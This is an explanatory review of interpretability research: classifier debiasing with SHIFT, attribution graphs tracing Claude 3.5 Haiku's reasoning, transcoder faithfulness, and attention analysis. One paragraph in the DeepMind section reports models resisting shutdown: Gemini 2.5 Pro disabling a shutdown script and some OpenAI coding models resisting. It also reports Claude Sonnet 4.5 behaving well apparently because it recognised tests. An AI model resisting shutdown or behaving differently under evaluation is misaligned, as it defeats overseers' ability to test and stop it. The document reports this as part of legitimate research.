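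Their procedure is called SHIFT. They traced the features that affected the classifier's predictions, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma, and looked at the texts that activated each one and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the profession. One of these was active on words about women in biographies and promoted "husband" and "née". They kept the relevant features, such as one for words related to nursing. Then they set the irrelevant features to zero and, in a further version, also retrained the linear layer on the same biased data.

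The most informative baseline, concept bottleneck probing, uses representations alone. The researchers chose 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and measured how similar the model's representation of a biography was to its representation of each keyword. A new classifier then received only these 20 similarities. It didn't have to know which variables affected the original classifier. These are the results on the balanced test, in percent:

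| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
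| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen using test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The gender columns show how often the prediction matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession. The original classifier had mostly learned gender. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labels that separated gender from profession.

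Without retraining, SHIFT beat concept bottleneck probing on Pythia but scored 14 points lower on Gemma, where removing 43 features had also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions. Retraining repaired that damage without bringing the bias back.

Marks and colleagues had planned to try SHIFT with neurons too, but they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, an advantage SHIFT did not have. This still worked less well than SHIFT, because the neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about the profession.

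To use SHIFT, someone has to know which features affect the prediction and what each one responds to, but the method doesn't use the circuit's edges between features. The experiment is therefore good evidence that causal effects on the output are worth measuring, but it provides little evidence about whether it is useful to know how internal variables affect one another.

### Neurons before the layer mixes them

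The case for features over neurons has since weakened. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons, including that of Marks and colleagues, used the wrong neurons because they took the entries of an MLP layer's output. The layer's second matrix has already mixed many neurons into each entry, so there is no particular reason for a single entry to mean anything.

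Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement task on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, using the neurons' activations from before this mixing. These gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the MLP outputs did. A gap remained between neurons and sparse autoencoder features, but it closed when they replaced integrated gradients with RelP. RelP runs the network normally but treats it as linear when calculating gradients, for instance by holding the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their setup. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to the best feature circuits.

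Neurons also have no error nodes, because together they are exactly what the layer computes, and using them doesn't require training an autoencoder. But a small circuit can still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 edges among their 1,000 most important neurons to reach 80% faithfulness, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They rely on neuron descriptions written by another language model. The low ratings that Pythia's neurons received don't show whether Llama's are readable, because Pythia's were a different kind of neuron in a much smaller model.

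### Grouping neurons by their contributions

If there are too many neurons, we can try to group them. Sparse autoencoders usually group neurons that are active together, so the groups describe the network's representations. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) instead groups neurons that affect the output together. Its method, CODEC, has been applied mainly to image classifiers.

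For each of 50,000 photographs, they used integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel of the network ResNet-50 contributed to the score of the predicted class. A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of on the activations. Each direction it learned, which they call a mode, is a set of channels that tend to raise the output on the same images.

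Activations and contributions can differ a lot. A highly active channel may be responding to a background texture that has no effect on the answer, or it may lower the score. At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Modes built from contributions also corresponded more closely to particular classes, especially in the middle layers. When Melander and colleagues removed the 2% of channels most important to the two best modes for black widow spiders, the network became much worse at recognising black widows but stayed about as good at recognising other classes. They generally needed to remove fewer channels to eliminate a class when they chose the channels by contribution rather than by activation.

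Part of this advantage is built in. CODEC measures contributions to the class that the network predicts, so the autoencoder's input already contains information about that class. The modes leave out negative contributions. Removing channels worked less well in a vision transformer than in ResNet-50, and for language models the team has only examined how the computation scales. A mode shows which neurons push the output in the same direction, but not whether one of them affects another or whether they interact in the strict sense.

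### When simpler methods are enough

All these methods take a lot of work, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team doubts that the effort is usually worthwhile. In late 2025 the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It recommends method minimalism, which means starting with prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and using something more complicated only if these fail. It also recommends measuring progress by results on tasks with a clear outcome instead of by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations.

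One reason was that the team had expected classifiers built on a few sparse autoencoder features to generalise better to new kinds of data than ordinary probes, and they mostly didn't. Another was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this example to argue that simple steering can work better than more complex methods.

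In a third case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They told it in the prompt that shutdown took priority, and it then always complied. No one had to look inside the network. (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.)

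The classifier experiment partly answers this view. It has a measurable outcome and a simpler competitor, which SHIFT with retraining beat on both models, by 21 points for the worst group on Pythia and by 6 on Gemma. It also didn't require anyone to know beforehand that gender was the problem. The DeepMind team still expects autoencoders to be useful for discovering things like this that nobody thought to look for, but thinks it is better to build a dataset once there is a specific thing to study.

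Many people would have suspected gender after a glance at the training data. Many of the removed features detected names and pronouns, but the comparison didn't include the obvious alternative of deleting these words from the biographies. On Gemma, 20 keywords and a probe achieved most of the improvement. The DeepMind team also warns that results from very small models may not carry over to the most capable ones, and Pythia-70M is among the smallest language models.

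Its argument is about how researchers should spend their time, not about whether circuits exist. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and thinks part of the field should pursue it. The team also doesn't object to complicated methods that verifiably work, and would count circuit tracing as a standard method to try if someone has already trained the necessary tools for a model and tracing is easy.

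## Dallas, Texas, Austin: tracing one answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in training. Both would produce the same answer, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model uses. Finding "Texas" in the activations with a probe wouldn't show this either.

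*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model arrives at this answer. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method, which replaces parts of the model with more readable ones and calculates how these affect one another on a single prompt.

### Imitating a layer instead of copying its activations

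Marks and colleagues built their circuits using sparse autoencoders, which only reconstruct activations and don't show how one feature affects another through the thousands of neurons in an MLP layer. They therefore had to estimate these effects from gradients.

A transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output, so it imitates what the layer does. Each of its features works in three steps:

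1. It takes the dot product of the residual stream with its encoder vector, which is the direction the feature responds to.
2. If the result is above a threshold, this number becomes the feature's activation. Otherwise the activation is zero.
3. It multiplies its decoder vector by the activation and adds the result to the predicted output.

As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises having many features active at once. The features then replace the neurons. The only non-linear step is each feature's threshold, and for any given prompt we know which features passed it.

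Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from one layer but contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. The prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ aᵢ dᵢ,ℓ,

where the sum covers all features i in layers up to and including ℓ, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ,ℓ is its decoder vector for layer ℓ.

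The extra decoders make the results easier to read, because networks often repeat the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced it to features in layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph can't show this, even if the model works that way.

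The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Its predictions have a normalised error of 21.7%. Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for training AI.

### A stand-in that works for one prompt

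Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with the transcoder produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. They tested one on an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test left out the easiest tokens, because it used only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

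They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, with three changes:

- At every token and layer, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. These are error nodes, like those in Marks and colleagues' circuits.
- They fix all attention weights at the values from the original model's run on the prompt.
- They also fix the normalisation. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the network divides the vector by a number that depends on the vector's size, and this number now stays constant.

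The error nodes guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The three changes are meant to make the effect of one feature on another simple to calculate. With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between two features is addition and multiplication by constants, so doubling the earlier feature's activation would double its direct contribution to the later one.

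### Calculating an edge

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t), with w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ e_t.

- a_s is the activation of s on this prompt.
- w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of s on the input to t.
- The sum goes over the layers ℓ to which s writes before t reads.
- d_s,ℓ is the decoder vector of s for layer ℓ.
- J_ℓ is a matrix that describes how a vector written at the source's token in layer ℓ arrives at the target's token and layer. It adds up all routes through the residual stream and the attention heads, using the fixed attention weights.
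- e_t is the encoder vector of t.

For example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. Feature s has an activation of 4, and for each unit of activation it writes (0.3, 0) to layer 5 and (0.1, 0.2) to layer 6. Feature t reads from layer 7 at a later token with encoder vector (1, 0.5). The only path from s to t is through an attention head that multiplies what it carries by 0.5. The contribution through layer 5 is 0.5 × (0.3 × 1 + 0 × 0.5) = 0.15, and through layer 6 it is 0.5 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1. Their sum, w, is 0.25, so the edge is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

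A feature's activation equals the sum of the edges into it if that sum exceeds its threshold, and is zero otherwise. Suppose the edge from s to t is 1, the other edges into t add up to 2, and the threshold is 2.5. The activation of t is then 3. Removing s would reduce the sum to 2, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall by 3, to zero. If the other edges had added up to 10, removing s would have lowered the activation by only 1. So although edges are additive, the features they lead to can still interact in the strict sense.

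These numbers are exact for the local replacement model, but they describe Haiku itself only if the transcoder's features compute the same thing in the same way as the neurons they replace. The graph also leaves out the features' influence on where the attention heads attend.

### From millions of edges to a readable graph

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each token, the error nodes, and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of which have little effect on the output.

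To find the ones that do, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the matrix of influences is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A² covers paths with two edges, A³ covers paths with three, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "Austin", and "Dallas" also supplies 10% of the input to "Austin" directly. The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4.

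The pruning rule keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges among them that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that both cut-offs are arbitrary. Because the rule uses absolute values, a path that raises the output doesn't cancel one that lowers it, so the rule can keep a node whose net effect is zero.

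A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand into supernodes. They need these groups partly because features are often narrower than the concepts people have in mind. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

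In Lindsey and colleagues' simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, three paths matter most:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate features that promote the output "Austin".
- "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also activate the "say Austin" features.
- "Dallas" features activate the "say Austin" features directly.

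Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps here, alongside a shortcut. Because the graph describes the local replacement model, they tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values.

Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" itself led the model to give answers that weren't capitals. The "Dallas" branch therefore selects the state and the "capital" branch selects the kind of answer, and both are needed to produce "Austin".

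The most convincing experiment replaced the intermediate step. When the prompt said "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", the graph had "California" features in place of the "Texas" ones. Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The Dallas prompt doesn't mention California, and an association between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer, so the later part of the network must be able to take a state from these features and find its capital. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but they required stronger activations.

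The experiments have some built-in limits. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers calculate the changed MLP outputs once, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the rest of the network run normally. Up to that layer, the direct effects on other features come from the same arithmetic used to build the graph, so if "Texas" weakens when the researchers inhibit "Dallas", this may confirm only their own calculation. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

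To change some answers, the researchers also had to set features well below zero or activate new ones more strongly than normal. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that each group of features captures only part of the mechanism, so the experimenter must compensate for the rest. This makes it hard to tell how much each route normally contributes. The swap to California shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not that the model normally produces "Austin" mainly through that step.

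### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In a second case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. Features there respond to the sound of "it" and activate features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promote the word at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to start the line without a plan and look for a rhyme at the end, as a model that writes one token at a time could do.

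They inhibited the features for both candidates and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break token.

The planned word also influences the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons. When the researchers inhibited "rabbit", the model chose a different transition that suited "habit". They also activated "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems and let the model write the whole second line. The line ended with the intended word in 70% of cases. For instance, a poem about moonlight ended in "verdant green" instead of "peaceful night".

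Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have no feature for the word.

In 2026, Hanna and Ameisen followed this up in open models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes their analysis as setting two falsifiable conditions: features must predict the word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect which word it writes. Haiku's "rabbit" features meet both. Neither condition concerns the words in between, so a model could meet them by storing a rhyme early and ignoring it until the end of the line. The changed transitions in Haiku are evidence that it uses the rhyme before then.

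### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the graph's influence values for each pair. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. Some of this agreement is automatic, for the same reason as in the Dallas experiments. Influence over all paths best predicted how much each ablation changed the output, followed by direct edges and then the feature's activation.

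In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original 18-layer model, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two results was about 0.8. The errors grew from layer to layer, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. They suspect that the fixed normalisation is responsible, since a real network would rescale an unusually large vector. Their graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of effects than for long ones, and for the direction of an effect than for its strength.

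The error nodes also indicate how much is missing. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that leads back to the tokens of the prompt, and the rest leads back to error nodes. On a sample prompt, the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled letters. Nearly all nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

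The graphs also omit inactive features, even when an answer depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that make it more likely to say it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan won't include the suppressed features unless the researcher adds them. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

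Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, understanding a single circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. The Dallas case is good evidence that a two-step mechanism exists in Haiku, but it helps little in estimating how often the model reasons this way, because the team chose cases that the method could explain.

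### The right output by the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately and still compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that replaces each number in a list by its absolute value. Two simple neurons are enough for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned features that closely matched these neurons. He then made 5% of the inputs identical copies of one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now also learned a feature that detects this particular list and outputs all of it.

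The original layer treats p like any other input, so nothing in the layer corresponds to this feature. The transcoder learned it because training penalises active features. The general solution needs three active features for the three ones in p, while a special feature for p can replace all three. Such a feature appears only if training both repeats p and penalises activity, and it becomes more likely as either the repetition or the penalty increases.

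The output is correct on p itself, so we would notice the difference only by changing the input. Suppose the feature outputs p × ReLU(p·x − 2), and no other feature is active. For x = p, the dot product is 3, so each of the first three outputs is 1. If we lower the first input to 0.5, the correct output starts with 0.5, 1, 1, but the dot product falls to 2.5 and the feature outputs 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. Each of these outputs depends on all three inputs, while each output of the original layer depends only on its own input. An attribution graph for p would therefore show connections that the layer doesn't have.

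Olah tried adding a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table that lists how fast each output changes with each input. The added term removed the special feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah warns that we shouldn't expect a transcoder's Jacobian to match a real network's perfectly, because the network's neurons represent several things at once. He calls the note very preliminary. It concerns one artificial layer, and a transcoder for a real model has less freedom than this example may suggest, because it has to match the output of every layer.

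A related problem, more directly relevant to the Dallas prompt, is that cross-layer transcoders can hide the intermediate steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small model that computes logical functions in a known way. The transcoders can rewrite a deep, multi-step circuit as a sum of shallow, one-step circuits that still matches the model's behaviour. This can happen because an early feature can write directly to late layers, so it can supply a result that the original network computes in stages.

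If the same thing happened in Haiku, it would make the route through Texas look weaker than it is and add direct routes from Dallas to Austin, but it wouldn't create a false Texas step. The evidence is therefore better for the two-step route than for the shortcut. The swap to California also supports the two-step route but doesn't test the shortcut. One way to check the shortcut would be to build the graph with per-layer transcoders, whose features can't supply the output of later MLP layers.

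### Replications and extensions

Other groups soon rebuilt the method for models with public weights. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind describes two public libraries, Circuit Tracer and EleutherAI's Attribute. By the time of the review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added a library for training cross-layer transcoders at larger scale. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes a way to group features automatically, which would reduce the manual work of forming supernodes.

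The review reports a graph for a similar prompt about Dallas in Gemma-2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku. "Texas" features became active before "say Austin" features, and there were again direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Another group found features in Llama 3.2 1B that mark the ends of clauses. The model uses them on ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" can be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the fragment.

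Goodfire applied cross-layer transcoders to GPT-2's completion of year ranges, one of the tasks in the ACDC study, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some features, active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. This differs from an earlier account of the same behaviour, and the Goodfire team noted that the features respond to very narrow ranges of inputs. The training penalty on active features probably explains some of this narrowness, so we can't assume that GPT-2 itself divides the task this way.

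Addition raises the same difficulty. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out the last digit. The second path includes a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they inhibited the final 9, it answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Other researchers had found that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much like the circles in modular addition. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, the graphs don't recover this structure because transcoders aren't trained to preserve geometry. They compare an attribution graph to a trace of one run of a program. The graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers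 in general.

The review also compares ways of training transcoders. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. Further training to make the replacement model's outputs match GPT-2's more closely reduced the divergence between them from 0.33 to 0.20. The replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so a replacement model that imitates the output better doesn't necessarily produce more complete graphs.

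In 2026, researchers extended the tools to new comparisons and other kinds of model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* uses transcoders to describe how the MLP layers of a mathematics model changed when it learned to reason at length. It identifies features that are necessary and sufficient for the trained model to produce words that express hesitation. Removing these features shortened the model's answers, often without making them less accurate.

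*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4B, which accepts images as well as text. The researchers trained a transcoder for each layer and report that the resulting features each had a single recognisable meaning. Human experts then derived the final circuits from the attribution graphs.

*DifFRACT* (2026) covers the image generators FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These diffusion models start with random noise and remove it step by step, processing the prompt's text and the image in separate streams. Most of the attribution comes from the text stream early in this process and later shifts to the image stream. *DifFRACT* also tests whether changing several features together can correct the colours that the models give objects by default. Choosing features that were connected in the graph worked more often and ruined the object less often than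 choosing features that were merely active together, but it still ruined a third of the objects on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

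## Why attention goes where it does: pairs of features

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features at the first mention directly to the output "Sally". So Haiku gives this answer because some attention heads attended to "Sally", but the graph doesn't explain why they attended there rather than to "visiting" or "sad".

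The method doesn't explain why attention goes where it does, because it holds all attention weights fixed. It also sums the contributions of all heads, so we can't see which ones carried the information. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) fill both gaps in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They say these gaps made the earlier graphs useless for many prompts.

### A score as a sum over pairs

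Let x be the residual stream vector at the position that receives information, and y the vector at a position it might attend to. The query is W_Q x and the key is W_K y, where W_Q and W_K are matrices of the head's weights. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention score is

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W y, with W = W_Qᵀ W_K.

We can use a sparse autoencoder to write x as a sum of features with directions uᵢ and activations fᵢ, and y as a sum of features with directions vⱼ and activations gⱼ, each plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out gives

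score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms that involve the constants and errors.

Each term in the double sum comes from one feature at the first position and one at the second. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution and list the terms by size.

For example, when the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Suppose two features are active at the last "Mary" and two at "Sue", with the activations shown in brackets. The third number in each product is uᵢᵀ W vⱼ, which is how strongly the head matches the two features:

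| | Key: word after "Mary" (3) | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Query: name of an aunt or uncle (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The score is 5. Removing the "Mary" feature, the "word after Mary" feature, or both would lower it to 2. The interaction in the strict sense is therefore 5 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 3, which is the whole term. Each pair follows the AND rule.

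The numbers are invented, but Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku. The two matching pairs contributed strongly and the mixed pairs did not, so the heads apply at least two separate criteria. Other pairs also contributed, including one that combined the constant on the query side with general features for names. This suggests these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current word is.

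### From scores to weights

The head then normalises the scores with the softmax function:

weight of position s = exp(score of s) / (sum of exp(score) over all positions).

This makes the importance of a pair depend on the other positions. Suppose "Sue" has a score of 5 and its only competitor has a score of 4, so "Sue" gets a weight of 0.73. If we remove a pair that adds 2 to the score for "Sue", the weight falls to 0.27. If the competitor's score is 0 instead, removing the same pair only lowers the weight from 0.99 to 0.95. A feature that adds 2 to both scores doesn't change the weights.

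A head may attend to one word mainly because something lowers another word's score. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms, including negative ones, at every position, but have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

Franco and colleagues, who found the two clusters of GPT-2 circuits for different name orders, account for the softmax directly by estimating how much each signal affects the final attention weight and recomputing the weights at all positions after removing each signal. An earlier version of their method used only the attention scores, before the softmax. With the new version, the average circuit for the two-name task in Gemma-2-2B shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections. Part of this reduction came from also testing each component separately along each direction.

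The signals' directions come from the head's own matrix W, so finding them doesn't require training an autoencoder. However, the signals can be hard to describe. Descriptions written by a language model passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 but only 31% in Gemma.

### How Haiku finds Aunt Sally

To use QK attribution, we have to know which heads to look at. For a feature s and a feature t one layer later, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of the edge each head h carries:

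loading = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × (attention weight of h from t's position to s's position).

Here a_s and a_t are the activations, v_s and v_t are the directions, and V_h and O_h are the matrices the head uses to read information and write it back. If the features were several layers apart, the information could take many routes. With ten heads per layer, it could pass through any one head or bypass them all, giving 11³ = 1,331 routes through three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using autoencoder features at every layer. But they lose the simple arithmetic that transcoders provide for MLP layers, so the effects they calculate there may hold only for the prompt they studied.

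For the Aunt Sally prompt, they describe the following steps:

1. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the word before it, "Aunt". The main pair is a "first name" feature in the query and a "title before a name" feature in the key, which is also active on words such as "Mr."
2. These heads carry the information about "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates features for "the last word was Aunt".
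3. At the second "Aunt", a small set of heads attends to the first "Sally". They seem to combine two criteria: whether the word is a name at all, and whether it is the name of an aunt or uncle.
4. These heads carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt", where it activates features that promote the output "Sally".

GPT-2's induction heads also rely on earlier heads that record the preceding word. We can now see that Haiku's induction heads also use information about what kind of word to attend to.

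Kamath and colleagues tested the third step by reducing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only when calculating the attention scores, so the information available to be copied stayed the same. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead, which is good evidence that these features affect where the heads attend.

They had to make this change in about 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect this is due to self-repair, where later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. Their account leaves out word order, which probably matters. If the prompt mentioned several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, and the pairs above don't explain how.

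### Checking whether bananas are yellow

In the Sally case, QK attribution adds detail to a mechanism researchers already knew about. In another case, Haiku is asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", or "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected.

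In the graph for "yellow", the answer leads back to a feature for plausible properties of things. In the graph for "red", it leads back to a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both features get strong input from "banana", mostly from general features for nouns and some for bananas. These inputs differ slightly between the two prompts, but the differences don't explain why they activate a different feature in each.

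The difference is in the heads that carry the information. Kamath and colleagues call the two groups concordance heads and discordance heads. The colour features are in the query and the banana features are in the key:

| Pair | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" and "banana" | higher | lower |
| "red" and "banana" | lower | higher |

Neither the colour nor the fruit alone determines which heads attend, so the model compares the two in the attention scores. A graph with fixed attention shows only what happens after that comparison.

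To test this, they increased a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads on the original prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling a single head's output could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" required a stronger intervention than the reverse, perhaps because several concordance heads check different things and their outputs all have to agree.

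The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", a query feature for numbers that go up in fives matches the 5 in the key. Again, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that Haiku calculated the sum before checking it. They call their conclusions about these heads preliminary and don't yet know which other properties the heads can check.

QK attribution gave a less complete explanation of how Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The heads that select the answer respond to "correct answer" features in the key, and respond more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by moving these features between the options. But error nodes hid most of what activated the "correct answer" features, so we know how Haiku selects the option marked as correct but not fully how it determines which one is correct.

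### When one head is the wrong unit

In all these cases, several heads do the same job, and one head may also do several jobs. For example, some heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also copy words and complete acronyms. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with networks that represent more concepts than they have neurons. It complicates QK attribution because a head's score adds up the pairs for all its jobs, and no single head fully explains any job.

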